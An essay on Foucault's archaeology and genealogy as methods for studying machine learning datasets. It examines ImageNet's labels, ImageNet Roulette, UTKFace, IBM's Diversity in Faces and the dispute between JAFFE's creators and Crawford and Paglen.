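# Genealogy as a method for studying machine learning datasets

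## Datasets, benchmarks and Foucault's two ways of writing history

Genealogy, as the French philosopher and historian Michel Foucault (1926–1984) used the word, is a way of writing history that starts from a practice people now take for granted and traces how it came about through particular choices, institutions, conflicts and accidents. Foucault wrote genealogies of the prison and of modern sexuality. Since 2020, researchers have applied the method to datasets, the collections of examples used to develop or test machine learning systems. Others have called their studies of datasets archaeology, Foucault's name for the method he used before genealogy.

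### From categories to benchmarks

A machine learning system learns its behaviour from examples, whereas an ordinary program follows rules written by a programmer. In supervised learning, every example has a label, which is the category or value that the system should learn to give, such as "teapot" for a photograph of a teapot. To build a supervised image dataset, the creators first choose a list of categories, then collect images that might belong to them, often from the web. People, usually called annotators, label each image or confirm a label it already has. Finally, the creators divide the images into a training set, from which the model learns, and a test set, which they hold back to measure how the model does on images it wasn't trained on.

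At each step the creators could have decided otherwise. MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits from 1998, shows how much the division into training and test images can matter. *Datasets*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, recounts its making. The digits came from the US standards agency NIST, which had taken its training examples from two thousand Census Bureau employees and its test examples from five hundred high school students. A model trained on the employees' handwriting was therefore tested on the students'. The creators of MNIST shuffled the two groups together, rescaled and centred the digits, and divided them again so that both parts contained both kinds of writer, which changed what the test measured. The exact procedure was then forgotten, and two researchers had to reconstruct it some twenty years later by matching MNIST images to NIST images.

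A benchmark is a dataset and a metric that a research community uses to compare systems. For MNIST the metric was the percentage of test digits that a system got wrong, and Yann LeCun, one of the dataset's creators, kept an informal table of results on a personal website. In February 1999 the entries ran from 12.0 per cent for a simple linear classifier down to 0.7 per cent for the best neural network. Such a table lets people who have never met compare their work, and a lower number counts as progress. The dataset also defines the problem, because someone who sets out to improve "digit recognition" ends up working with the digits, image size and writers that the creators happened to choose.

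ImageNet went through the same steps on a far larger scale. Its creators took their categories from WordNet, a database of English that groups nouns into sets of synonyms ("car" and "automobile" share one) and arranges the sets in a tree, with "chair" under "furniture". For each category they searched the web and the photo-sharing site Flickr and kept the results as candidates. They then used crowdwork, small paid tasks that many remote workers take on through a platform, in this case Amazon Mechanical Turk. A worker looked at a candidate image and decided whether it matched the category already assigned to it. About 49,000 workers in 167 countries did this over several years, and the database grew to over 14 million images. The usual figure for its categories is about 20,000, though *Datasets* gives about 32,000 for the release of autumn 2011. From 2010 to 2017 a yearly contest, the ImageNet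 Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, used a subset of 1,000 categories, and when practitioners say "ImageNet" they usually mean the 2012 version of that subset. It contains 118 breeds of dog and only three kinds of person: groom, baseball player and scuba diver.

*Datasets* finds no clear reason why those thousand categories were chosen, though it connects the dog categories with vision researchers' interest at the time in telling many similar classes apart. Someone who downloads the files today sees the categories simply as the task. This is naturalization, in which users forget that people made an object through choices and come to treat it as given. Foucault spent much of his career studying the same kind of forgetting in medicine, psychiatry and punishment.

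### Archaeology

In *The Archaeology of Knowledge* (1969), Foucault set out a method he had already used, more or less explicitly, in histories of madness, clinical medicine and the human sciences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michel Foucault*, its premise is that rules beyond those of grammar and logic govern what people can think and say in a given field and period, and that people follow them unawares. The archaeologist works out these rules from what people wrote.

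This work studies discourse, the body of statements and underlying conventions through which a field defines its objects and problems. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michel Foucault (1926–1984)*, Foucault did not equate a statement with its content or with the sounds or marks that carry it, because a statement is also defined by its relations to other statements. The sentence "this man is mad" would thus be one statement in a seventeenth-century order of confinement and another in a psychiatrist's report. Foucault used "archive" for the system that governs how statements function, and he described archaeology as excavating that archive. He deliberately left authors and their intentions in the background.

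In *The Order of Things* (1966), Foucault used the method to compare different sciences within the same period. A conventional historian would instead follow each science forward in time, from early writing on wealth to modern economics, or from natural history to biology. *What is a "history of the present"?* (Garland, 2014) summarises Foucault's finding that writings on life, language and labour from one period had more in common with each other than with later writings on their own subjects. Foucault took this as evidence that each period had a shared structure of thought, which he called an episteme. On his account, Renaissance scholars looked for resemblances between things, while those of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries sought to represent the world in ordered tables and signs. Modern thought centres on "man" as both the one who knows and the object of knowledge.

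A comparison of this kind can unsettle a reader by showing that intelligent people once thought quite differently and managed well enough. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, archaeological analysis by itself could not explain what caused the shift from one way of thinking to another. It therefore left out the particular events that produced present ways of thinking, which may be the best evidence that those ways of thinking are contingent.

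### Genealogy and its source in Nietzsche

The word "genealogy" comes from Friedrich Nietzsche's *On the Genealogy of Morals* (1887), written partly against Paul Rée, who had explained morality as a steady development out of usefulness. In *Nietzsche, Genealogy, History*, an essay first published in French in 1971, Foucault (1977) argues that Rée wrongly assumed that words had kept their meaning and that desires had always pointed the same way. A historian who assumes this can project what morality does today back to its beginning and conclude that little changed in between.

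Foucault builds the essay on three German words that translators usually render as "origin". He wants to give up the search for *Ursprung*, an origin where the essence of a thing is complete and pure and the truth about it can be found. A historian who examines actual beginnings finds a mixture of unrelated things. In an example Foucault takes from Nietzsche, the precision of scientific method owed a good deal to scholars' passions, their hatred of one another and their endless arguments.

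*Herkunft*, or descent, is ancestry. A family has more ancestors the further back you trace it, and so does a concept or an institution that looks like one thing today. The genealogist follows these many lines and records "the errors, the false appraisals, and the faulty calculations" that a tidier history would leave out. *Entstehung*, or emergence, is the moment at which something appears, and Foucault describes it as a confrontation between forces of unequal strength. The purpose a thing has now cannot explain how it emerged. The eye, he writes, served hunting and war before it served contemplation, and punishment has at different times meant revenge, compensation for a victim, the exclusion of an aggressor and the creation of fear. Rules have no fixed purpose either, since another group can seize them and turn them against those who made them. Foucault adds that no one is responsible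 for an emergence, because it happens in the space between the contending parties, so a genealogist does not look for a culprit or a founder.

Both methods are used to show that something is contingent, meaning that it came about through particular circumstances and could have been otherwise. They also require a lot of evidence. Foucault calls genealogy "gray, meticulous, and patiently documentary", and he expects a vast accumulation of source material.

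Foucault admits that Nietzsche often used the three words interchangeably, even within the *Genealogy*, so the sharp distinction is largely Foucault's own. Saar (2002), in *Genealogy and Subjectivity*, finds the direction of Nietzsche's genealogical books already laid out in the earlier essay *On the Advantage and Disadvantage of History for Life*, and thinks Foucault could rely on that text almost exclusively. This seems too strong, since Foucault's footnotes cite *The Gay Science*, *The Dawn*, *Human, All Too Human* and several other books. Saar's point fits best where Foucault attacks historians who claim to judge the past without a standpoint of their own. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Foucault's genealogies more meticulously historical than anything Nietzsche attempted, and Foucault's book on the prison supports this.

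### The prison as a worked example

Foucault's *Discipline and Punish* (1975) opens with two documents. The first describes the execution in Paris in 1757 of Damiens, condemned for attacking the king. Executioners tore his flesh with hot pincers before horses pulled him apart in front of a crowd. The second is a timetable from eighty years later for a house of young prisoners in Paris, with drum-rolls for rising, nine hours of work and two of lessons. Foucault suspects that historians have too readily accepted the usual explanation for this change, that people became more humane, and so have not analysed it further.

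The French ordinance of 1670 did not list imprisonment among its serious penalties, and jurists maintained that prisons existed to hold people, not to punish them. Prisons also had a bad name because kings used sealed orders to lock people up without trial; a decree of March 1790 freed everyone held this way. The reformers of the period mostly wanted a range of public penalties, each visibly matched to its crime. Yet under the penal code of 1810, detention was almost the only penalty between fines and death. The change took under twenty years and was already visible in the bill that Le Peletier put before the Constituent Assembly. Its stated aim was pain for the violent, labour for the idle and shame for the degraded, but it proposed three forms of detention for serious crimes. One deputy, Chabroud, complained that a traitor and a man who had killed his father would both simply go to prison,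 as if a doctor had one remedy for every illness.

Foucault describes three ways of punishing that were available in the late eighteenth century. Under the old monarchy, punishment was a ceremony that marked the king's power on the criminal's body. The reformers imagined public punishments that would act as signs, from which citizens would learn to connect each crime with its penalty. In the prison, staff trained inmates' bodies and habits out of public view and largely by their own rules. Foucault asks why the prison prevailed when the reformers had objected to just this kind of secrecy and unchecked authority.

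Foucault answers that prisons drew on techniques developed elsewhere. In *Complete and austere institutions*, a chapter of the same book, he writes that the "prison form antedates its systematic use in the penal system". Armies, monasteries, schools and workshops had long been distributing people in space, dividing up their time, drilling them and watching them. He calls these methods discipline. When lawmakers needed a general penalty, they could use a tested way of handling large numbers of people.

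The descent of the prison, in the sense of the Nietzsche essay, runs through several places where people had different aims. Foucault begins with the Rasphuis of Amsterdam, which opened in 1596 for beggars and young offenders and combined compulsory paid work with a strict timetable. The founders of a similar house at Ghent argued that it would save on prosecutions and create new workers, whose competition would lower the cost of labour. English reformers added solitary confinement, a technique of Christian monks, and their bill of 1779 came about partly because American independence had ended the deportation of convicts. In 1790, under Quaker influence, the Walnut Street prison opened in Philadelphia. None of these people was trying to produce the French penal code of 1810, though their projects all contributed to a penalty that later seemed obvious.

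The deputies of the Constituent Assembly had found imprisonment odd, but it quickly came to look like the obvious penalty, for which Foucault gives two reasons. In a society that treats liberty as something everyone owns equally, taking it away seems the fairest penalty, and a judge can measure it in days and years much as an employer measures wages. Prisons also seemed familiar because they resembled barracks, strict schools and workshops. Within two generations, at a penitentiary congress in Brussels in 1847, an official named Van Meenen stated as a law of history that imprisonment had risen through the progress of ideas and morals and not by chance.

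The prison's results did not explain its survival either. Between 1820 and 1845, critics called it a failure in terms that Foucault found repeated almost unchanged in the 1970s. In a parliamentary debate in 1831, for instance, one speaker reported that 38 per cent of those released from the central prisons had been convicted again. The standard reply was to apply the same penitentiary techniques more thoroughly. An institution's survival is therefore weak evidence that it works.

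### Power, knowledge and kinds of person

Foucault's account of the prison rests on the claim that power is a network of relations through which people act on one another. He rejects the common ideas that power is something a ruler or class possesses and uses to forbid things, and that knowledge flourishes where power is absent. In his view, power also produces things, including knowledge. He argues that every power relation sets up a field of knowledge and that all knowledge involves power relations.

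The claim is hard to test in such a general form, but the Walnut Street prison offers a concrete example. When a prisoner arrived, the administration received a report on his crime, its circumstances and his behaviour before and after sentencing. Staff noted his conduct daily, and twelve inspectors, visiting in pairs each week, decided who deserved a shorter term. From 1797 the prison sorted inmates into four classes, based less on their crimes than on the character they seemed to show. Nobody could have compiled these records about people who were free to leave, and the records in turn determined how long each man was held. In *The means of correct training*, another chapter of *Discipline and Punish*, Foucault reduces the method to three instruments: observation by superiors, judgement against a norm, and the examination, which combines the two. A school examination works in the same way,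 since it establishes what pupils know and makes them study.

Such records also gave rise to a new kind of person. A court deals with an offender who has committed an act, but prison staff had to change a whole life, so they needed to know about the person's upbringing, temperament and habits. Foucault calls the person these files describe the delinquent, who is in some sense criminal before the crime and apart from it. Writers of the time soon began to sort delinquents into species. A doctor named Ferrus prescribed a different regime for each of three types of convict: those of superior intelligence who had been perverted by bad tendencies or bad reasoning, passive ones who drifted into crime, and incapable ones.

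Foucault treats delinquents as real. He says that the modern "soul", the inner self that prison reformers set out to correct, is also real, and that practices of punishment and supervision continually produce it. A category like "delinquent" can help bring about the facts that seem to confirm it, because it affects the people whom officials place in it. Released convicts had to carry a passport that mentioned their sentence, employers turned them away, and some went back to theft.

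### History of the present

Foucault wrote that he had learned about the prison less from history than from the present. In the early 1970s, prisoners in several countries had revolted against cold and overcrowding, but also against tranquillizers and psychiatrists in model prisons. He called his project a history of the present, meaning an account of how a current arrangement came to exist. He did not want to write "a history of the past in terms of the present", which would mean reading today's ideas back into earlier times. Garland stresses that before turning to any archive, the genealogist must describe the practice as it now operates and say what is puzzling about it. If that diagnosis is poor, the genealogist will end up researching a question that doesn't matter.

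Historians have criticised the approach, especially Foucault's use of the Panopticon, a prison with a ring of cells around a central watchtower, for which the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham published his design in 1791. Foucault treats the design as the clearest expression of disciplinary power. Historians object that the government never built it, that Bentham nearly went bankrupt over it and that few architects copied it. Garland thinks this misses the point, because Foucault wanted to identify a principle that operates now, not to recount the history of one project. This answers the objection only partly, because Foucault also states that the Panopticon became the programme of most prison projects in the 1830s, a historical claim whose truth depends on what architects drew. He counts semicircular, cross-shaped and star-shaped plans as variants, which may explain some of the disagreement.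 Garland himself requires that a genealogist's historical claims be valid and verifiable. Whether even an accurate genealogy gives grounds for criticising a practice is a separate question.

### What archaeology would have missed

If Foucault had studied punishment only as an archaeologist, he could have shown that jurists of 1750 and criminologists of 1850 meant different things by crime. The jurists treated it as an attack on the sovereign, and the criminologists treated it as a symptom of a dangerous character. He could also have listed the rules by which each group defined its objects. But he could not have explained why imprisonment became the general penalty, because the texts on penal theory suggest a different outcome. The reformers largely won the argument in print, and the new codes adopted their principles. According to Foucault, the prison differed from their plans in the technology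 of the penalty and hardly at all in its theoretical foundation. The explanation lay in barracks, workshops and monasteries, and in how people used timetables and registers there.

Scholars dispute whether genealogy replaced archaeology or extended it. Garland presents *Discipline and Punish* as a break and judges *The Archaeology of Knowledge* a failed attempt to settle on a method that Foucault's next historical research made redundant. He concedes that the change was less abrupt than it appears, since the earlier books were also meant to disturb the present. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats archaeology as a continuing part of the work, in which archaeology uncovers the structure of a system of thought and genealogy shows which turns of history led to it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Foucault never repudiated the older method.

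The dates favour this second view. *The Illusion of Influence* (2019) places the writing of the Nietzsche essay between 1967 and 1970, and Foucault finished *The Archaeology of Knowledge* early in 1968, so he was working on both at about the same time. The prison book also seems to use both methods. Foucault compares the structures of three ways of punishing, including the mark, the sign and the trace that belong to each, as he compared structures in *The Order of Things*. He then has to turn to events to explain why one of the three prevailed. A study of ImageNet on the same plan would examine what its categories allow people to say about a picture, and would then need other documents to find out how those categories, rather than others, came to be in the dataset.

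## Crawford and Paglen's archaeology of image datasets

In September 2019 the media scholar Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen published *Excavating AI*, an essay that examines the categories and labels of ImageNet and several smaller image datasets. They called their method "an archeology of datasets", by which they meant cataloguing the principles and values behind a dataset's construction and working out which ways of life its categories present as normal. Their notes cite historians of classification and of photography but not Foucault. Their method also differs from his, since he compared many texts from one period, whereas they mostly examine the contents of one dataset at a time.

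The work began in 2017. In *9 Ways To See A Dataset*, Crawford recalls scanning spreadsheets and sifting through thousands of images by hand, partly for research and partly for the exhibition Training Humans, which opened at the Fondazione Prada in Milan a week before the essay appeared. ImageNet was too large to go through by hand (Crawford estimates it would take one person four and a half years at ten seconds an image), so the technical researcher Leif Ryge built automated tools for it.

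### Three layers

Crawford and Paglen divide a training set into three layers, examine them from the top down, and contend that all three are political. The top layer is the taxonomy, which is the whole collection of classes, including any nesting of one inside another. The middle layer is the class, a single category such as "apple". The bottom layer is the individual labelled image, such as one photograph filed under "apple".

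At each layer, Crawford and Paglen ask what a person would have to accept to use the dataset as it stands. Using a taxonomy of fruit means accepting that fruit is a sensible way to divide up pictures. Using the class "apple" means accepting that apples are one kind of thing and look enough alike for a machine to recognise them. Using an image from that class means accepting that it shows an apple. Few people would object to any of this for apples. But Crawford and Paglen borrow an idea from the linguist George Lakoff that some nouns are more "nouny" than others, so "apple" is more nouny than "light", and "light" more than "health". Nouns also range from descriptive to judgemental. Datasets hide these differences because every class has the same format, a name with a set of pictures attached.

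Crawford and Paglen end with the broader argument that training sets rest on a belief that each concept has a fixed, visible essence, so that pictures of "losers" share some pattern that pictures of "farmers" lack. Training requires less than this, because a model only has to find something in the pixels that correlates with the label, such as a tractor in the background of pictures of farmers. The belief in essences comes in later, when someone applies the model to a new face and treats its output as a fact about the person.

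### The people in ImageNet

ImageNet's taxonomy has nine top-level categories, including "person". Crawford and Paglen first look at how the categories are arranged. Under "natural object" they found "human body", and below that "adult body", which divides only into male and female. "Hermaphrodite" was in another branch, under "bisexual", which was under "sensualist". This arrangement amounts to a statement about intersex people, though no single label in the chain is one. Crawford and Paglen compare it with an old Library of Congress heading, "Abnormal Sexual Relations, Including Sexual Crimes". Librarians filed books on gay subjects under that heading until a campaign won a change in 1972.

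Crawford and Paglen counted 2,833 subcategories of "person". Those with the most pictures were "gal" (1,664), "grandfather" (1,662), "dad" (1,643) and "chief executive officer" (1,614). Many of the rest were jobs, hobbies or nationalities. Others were judgements, such as "bad person", "failure", "hypocrite" and "second-rater", and some were racist or misogynistic slurs. "Assistant professor" and "associate professor" had separate classes, although a promotion does not change how someone looks.

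At the third layer, a pregnant woman asleep in an aeroplane seat was labelled "snob", a young woman lying on a beach towel "kleptomaniac", and a child in sunglasses "failure, loser".

The dataset's contents are enough to show faults like these, since nothing in an archive could justify labeling a stranger's holiday photograph "kleptomaniac". ImageNet's own team reached much the same view of the classes in *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019), concluding that at most 158 of the 2,832 person categories they counted should stay, because the others were inappropriate for visual recognition. But Crawford and Paglen picked their examples from more than a million photographs and give no error rate for the images, so readers can't tell how common such labels were.

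The dataset's contents also don't show why the classes were there. Crawford and Paglen know that ImageNet inherited them from WordNet, but ImageNet's creators could have dropped them. In the *Wired* article *The Viral App That Labels You Isn't Quite What You Think* (Barber, 2019), Paglen says that the builders of such datasets "seem to have had no idea what's in them". The article also gives the creators' explanation, that the task was large and involved 160 million candidate images. Someone who had only the files could just as well suppose that the team read the list and thought it harmless.

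The subset of ImageNet used in its yearly contest included grooms, baseball players and scuba divers, all of which the ImageNet team later rated as safe and easy to picture. Crawford and Paglen's essay is therefore wrong to say that the subset left out the "person" category "for reasons that will soon become obvious". The phrase suggests that the organisers were avoiding the offensive labels, but this is a guess.

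### ImageNet Roulette

To show what the person categories could do, Paglen's studio trained a classifier on them using Caffe, an open-source deep learning framework, and put it online as ImageNet Roulette. Visitors uploaded a photograph, and the classifier labelled any face that a face detector found in it. The site then returned the picture with a box around the face and the label. If the detector found no face, the classifier labelled the whole scene. *ImageNet Roulette* states that its makers had removed proper nouns and any category with fewer than 100 pictures. It puts the number of labels at over 2,500, while Barber gives 2,395.

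Some results were apt. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Art Project Shows Racial Biases in Artificial Intelligence System*, the site labelled a photograph of John F. Kennedy "politician" and one of the broadcaster Diane Sawyer "newsreader". Others were merely odd, such as "nonsmoker" and "alliterator". But when Tabong Kima, a 24-year-old African-American man, uploaded a picture of himself with a friend, the site labelled him "wrongdoer, offender". Silicon Republic reported that it labelled the technology reporter Julia Carrie Wong with two anti-Asian slurs. The makers took the site offline on 27 September 2019 and said it had achieved its aims.

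Paglen writes in *ImageNet Roulette* that the project "lets the training set 'speak for itself'". This plays down what the makers contributed. They chose to train only on the person categories, and they built a classifier that assigned every picture a label from its list. With so many insults on the list, some visitors were bound to receive one. The experiment does show that the offensive classes held enough pictures for a standard program to learn them and apply them to strangers.

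The outputs also hint at associations in the pictures themselves. BuzzFeed News' *Here's How That Weird Face App Everyone Is Using Works* noted that its reporter and editor, both white men, received labels unrelated to race, while many people of colour received only an ethnic label, sometimes a racist one. This may well reflect whose photographs ImageNet holds under ethnic labels. But the evidence is results that users chose to post. A proper test would have run a fixed set of faces through the model and counted the labels for each group.

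Roulette is weak evidence about other systems. A classifier of this kind can only return labels it was trained on, and Barber points out that the models people reuse in research and products typically come from ImageNet's thousand-category contest version. Such a model could mislabel someone as a scuba diver, but not as a kleptomaniac, which isn't one of its categories. Crawford and Paglen do mention that researchers normally used ImageNet to recognise objects and rarely discussed its person categories.

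Alexander Wong, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, told Barber that people also appear in about 15 per cent of ImageNet's "nonperson" images. A model trained on these images could learn to associate Black people with the label "basketball", or computers with young white men. Barber thinks such biases are more likely to have reached widely used models than anything under "person". Finding them requires counting who appears in which images, which can't be done from a list of label names.

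A picture's label also does not show who chose it. The Mechanical Turk workers had only confirmed or rejected categories taken from WordNet, but the BBC's *'Racist' AI art warns against bad training data* reported that they had assigned the tags.

### Race, gender and the measurement of faces

UTKFace, a dataset from the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, contains over 20,000 photographs of faces. Each file name includes an age from 0 to 116, a digit for gender (0 for male, 1 for female) and a digit for race (0 for White, 1 for Black, 2 for Asian, 3 for Indian and 4 for "Others"). AICIP, the group that created the dataset, lists Hispanic, Latino and Middle Eastern people as examples of "Others".

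Crawford and Paglen object that the scheme allows only two genders and assumes that a photograph reveals a person's gender. The file names support this objection. They also compare the race codes with those of apartheid South Africa, whose government sorted the population into Black, White, Coloured and Indian by "appearance and general acceptance or repute" and reclassified many people, some more than once. The comparison is a fair warning about the harm such schemes have done, but it isn't evidence that the Tennessee researchers drew on South African categories or any other particular source.

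The file names don't show where the digits came from either. AICIP says on its web page that an algorithm called DEX estimated age, gender and race, and a human annotator then checked the results. A system trained on UTKFace therefore learns from DEX's estimates, checked by one person, as if they were facts about each face.

IBM also used DEX in *Diversity in Faces* (Merler, Ratha and colleagues, 2019), a dataset it released after critics had shown that its software often failed on people with darker skin. The team annotated about 970,000 faces from Flickr photographs using ten coding schemes. Three of these record distances, areas and ratios between points on the face, such as the width of the nose. The others cover symmetry, contrast, skin colour, age and gender as predicted by DEX, age and gender as judged by three crowdworkers, and pose and resolution. The team warned that DEX, because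 of its narrow training, was "not likely to be fair".

Crawford and Paglen criticize the coding schemes for using measurements that remind them of craniometry, the nineteenth-century practice of measuring skulls to rank races. They also complain that "diversity" has lost its political meaning in these schemes and now refers only to a wider range of face shapes.

The mathematics in IBM's paper supports the second complaint. Merler and colleagues took their measures of diversity from ecology, including Shannon's index, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of faces in class i. With S classes, H reaches its maximum, ln S, when every class has the same number of faces. Dividing H by ln S gives an evenness score with a maximum of 1. The crowdworkers had two gender labels, so the highest possible H was ln 2, or 0.693. The dataset scored 0.693, with an evenness of 1.000. By this measure its gender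 diversity is perfect, although every person in it had to be labelled male or female. Merler and colleagues acknowledge that oversimplified gender categories can produce technology that does not work fairly for everyone.

However, Crawford and Paglen are mistaken about how IBM collected the images. They write that the team assembled the dataset "specifically to achieve statistical parity" in skin tone, facial structure, age and gender. In the IBM paper that their essay cites, Merler and colleagues report that they filtered the photographs only by colour, size, quality and pose. They expected the faces to follow the distribution of the Flickr collection, which they knew to be skewed. Crawford and Paglen also write that the crowdworkers were on Amazon Mechanical Turk, while the IBM team names a platform called Figure Eight.

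Crawford and Paglen conclude that nobody can build training data from a neutral standpoint and that deleting offensive terms or balancing skin tones won't easily fix the problem. Brown (2025), in *Ethics and AI Classification*, finds Crawford's later book *Atlas of AI* ambiguous about whether the problems of AI classification can be solved at all. The same question applies to Crawford and Paglen's essay. If every choice of category is political, a dataset's creators can't justify dropping "kleptomaniac" and keeping "scuba diver" on that basis alone. They need a further standard, such as whether a camera can record what the category describes.

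### JAFFE and its creators' account

Crawford and Paglen introduce their three layers with a much smaller dataset, JAFFE (Japanese Female Facial Expression), in which ten women pose happiness, sadness, surprise, anger, disgust, fear and a neutral face. According to the essay, the dataset was intended to help machine learning systems recognise and label these emotions in new images. Crawford and Paglen argue that its taxonomy implies that emotions are valid visual concepts, that there are six of them plus a neutral state, and that a woman's expression has a fixed relationship to her true emotional state. They argue that its classes imply that a face can be neutral. At the level of the image, they object that a photograph labelled "angry" shows a woman imitating anger in a laboratory.

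Michael Lyons, who made JAFFE with Miyuki Kamachi and Jiro Gyoba, replied twice. *Excavating "Excavating AI"* (2020) is largely about consent. In *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated* (2021), he went through the passage almost sentence by sentence and called nearly every statement in it false.

By his account, the three planned the images in 1996 for an experiment on how people see faces. Kamachi recruited volunteers from the psychology department at Kyushu University. Each woman faced a camera through a sheet of semi-reflective plastic in which she could see herself, and released the shutter remotely. She worked from a Japanese word for each expression, without coaching, and took three or four pictures of each. The complete set has 219 images, but the public version has 213 because the team accidentally left out six.

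The experiment tested a model of early vision. In *Coding Facial Expressions with Gabor Wavelets (IVC Special Issue)*, an extended version of a 1998 conference article, Lyons, Kamachi and Gyoba (2020) passed each photograph through a set of Gabor filters. Each filter responds to light and dark patterns of one orientation and one scale (coarseness), much as certain cells in the visual cortex do. Six orientations and three scales gave 18 numbers for each of 34 points on the face. The model treated two photographs as similar if the numbers at corresponding points agreed well on average.

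Japanese women students rated each picture on a five-point scale for each of the six expressions. The average ratings gave each picture six coordinates, and the distance between two pictures represented how different they looked to people. Lyons and colleagues then checked whether the model and the students ranked pairs of pictures in the same order. The rank correlation averaged 0.57, against 0.37 for a control that used only the positions of facial features. The researchers did not use the emotion labels or train a classifier for this comparison. Lyons gives the number of raters as sixty, but the article lists 62 who rated all six expressions and another 30 who neither saw the fear pictures nor rated fear.

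So the essay was wrong about why JAFFE existed, and examining the photographs could not have revealed the error, because they would look the same if someone had made them to train a classifier. Lyons gives a good example of how unsafe it is to infer researchers' aims or beliefs from their materials. Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist whom Crawford and Paglen cite against the theory of six universal emotions, has run an experiment with five expressions and a neutral face, but nobody concludes from this that she believes there are five emotions.

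The essay's other mistakes were avoidable, because the dataset includes the evidence against them. Its README file lists the average ratings and warns that every expression is a mixture of emotions. In 81 per cent of the images, the highest-rated word matched the pose the woman had been asked to make. Fear poses matched least often, at 25 per cent, compared with the 17 per cent expected from guessing among six words. Without the fear poses, the overall figure rises to 93 per cent. Anyone who read the ratings along with the labels would have found graded judgements that sometimes contradict the labels, and no claim about what the women felt. Lyons adds that in a later study by him and others, 82 per cent of Japanese participants but only 34 per cent of Americans classified one of the anger poses as anger.

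Some of Lyons's objections are weaker. He complains that the volunteers "were not 'models'", yet an older web page by Lyons, Kamachi and Gyoba, *The Japanese Female Facial Expression (JAFFE) Database*, describes "10 Japanese female models". A newer page, *The Japanese Female Facial Expression (JAFFE) Dataset*, uses the word "volunteers" instead. The README equates the predominant expression in each image with the requested pose, but by the creators' own ratings the two differ in about one image in five. The 1998 research was also closer to machine learning than Lyons suggests. In the abstract of the extended article, he and his colleagues write that their results make an expression classifier possible and may help in designing human-computer interaction.

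In 1997 Zhengyou Zhang, a visiting computer vision researcher, heard Lyons give a talk and proposed training a neural network to sort the JAFFE images by expression. They trained it with the requested poses as labels and submitted the work to the same 1998 conference. Zhang wanted to claim that the network did better than people, but Lyons objected that it had been trained on the pose labels, whereas the students had rated the pictures without any such training. To Lyons's surprise, the dataset became a frequently used benchmark. By 2007 he was publicly questioning the value of competing on it.

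JAFFE was therefore already a training set when the first articles about it appeared, and one of its creators had helped to make it one. This counts in Crawford and Paglen's favour, because a researcher who scores a classifier by whether it returns the requested pose is treating the seven classes as the right answers. Several of the essay's assumptions describe that practice quite well, even though they misdescribe the 1996 experiment. Lyons himself acknowledges that users who had not read the documentation might mistake the labels for the posers' emotions.

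Whether an assumption does harm also depends on how the pictures are used. The women were acting, but this was no problem for the original experiment, which compared the model with what observers saw and did not depend on what the women felt. Crawford and Paglen also point out the acting in the Aerial Violent Individual dataset, for which 25 volunteers mimed punching, stabbing and other attacks so that researchers could train drones to pick out violent people in crowds. The acting is a serious objection in that case, because the drones would be watching real crowds. A critic can see the acting in both sets of pictures, but has to know what the pictures are for to judge whether it is a fault.

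### Consent and the journal's correction

Training Humans displayed more than a hundred JAFFE images, and in January 2020 a second exhibition showed some of them at a Prada event in a Paris restaurant. The women pictured had agreed to the use of their photographs in non-commercial scientific research. According to Lyons, the Fondazione Prada maintained that the exhibitions were such research. He found this untenable for shows with paid entry and a luxury brand behind them. Crawford had said in an interview that people who recognised themselves could have their pictures removed. Lyons replied that consent is meaningless unless it is obtained beforehand.

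In *Indiscretions of a Contemporary Artist*, Lyons recalls writing to Paglen within weeks of learning about the Milan show and getting only a vague answer. By August 2020, visitors' and journalists' photographs of the exhibits had spread across the web. One clearly showing a JAFFE volunteer's face was on sale at Getty Images until Lyons persuaded the agency to withdraw it. His complaint is hard to answer because Crawford and Paglen had themselves criticised IBM for using pictures of "unsuspecting people".

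Lyons draws a distinction that also bears on Crawford and Paglen's method. Researchers make constructed datasets by photographing people under known conditions, and scraped datasets by gathering images in bulk from the web. Both appear as rows of faces on a gallery wall, so a visitor has to read consent forms and terms of use to learn what the people pictured agreed to. JAFFE's current terms, on the repository page *The Japanese Female Facial Expression (JAFFE) Dataset* (1997), forbid exhibiting the images in museums and require anyone who uses them to cite Lyons's second reply.

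In June 2021 the journal *AI & Society* published Crawford and Paglen's *Excavating AI* (2021), a version of the essay that Lyons found nearly identical to the original. In *Correction to*, a notice dated 23 November, Crawford and Paglen (2021) reported that the editor-in-chief had removed a figure over copyright and consent, along with the sentence on JAFFE's intended purpose. The web version still had that sentence in August 2026. The notice mentions no change to the list of assertions that the essay attributes to JAFFE. Treating the two differently made some sense, because the sentence was a claim about what three researchers had planned in 1996, and their published work contradicts it. The list is an interpretation of the categories, which anyone can test against the labels and ratings in the files.

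## The proposal for a genealogy of datasets

Crawford and Paglen could not learn from ImageNet's files why its creators had kept a class such as "kleptomaniac", and answering that question requires a history of the dataset. Plasek (2016) had called for such histories three years earlier in *On the Cruelty of Really Writing a History of Machine Learning*, a three-page paper addressed to historians of computing. As Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog explain in *The Missing Interdiscipline*, Plasek reasoned that historians had neglected the large labelled datasets on which machine learning in particular depends because they had concentrated on artificial intelligence, a broader and vaguer subject. Plasek thought that histories of these datasets would show how human biases get into machine learning systems and spread.

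Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2020), in *Bringing the People Back In*, proposed a research programme that would supply them. Five of the six worked at Google and the sixth, Razvan Amironesei, at the University of San Francisco. They observed that research on unfair systems mostly measured which groups a dataset included. The usual remedy was to collect more data from the missing groups, often by exploitative means. They did not dismiss that research, but they also wanted to know who had made a dataset, why and in what circumstances. Denton, Hanna, Amironesei and colleagues (2021), in *On the genealogy of machine learning datasets*, quoted Plasek's call and applied the programme to ImageNet.

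The 2020 proposal starts from the premise that researchers rely on datasets as infrastructure and stop noticing infrastructure when it works. A history of how people built a dataset makes the forgotten choices visible again, so that others can contest them.

### Datasets as infrastructure

In this argument, infrastructure includes ideas as well as equipment, so a list of categories counts as infrastructure if other people's work depends on it. Denton and colleagues find that datasets serve as infrastructure in four ways.

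A training set determines what a model learns, and it often defines the problem too. Someone who wants to predict gender from a photograph would normally have to decide what gender means and how to measure it. A developer who downloads UTKFace gets both decisions already made, because each file name labels gender as 0 or 1.

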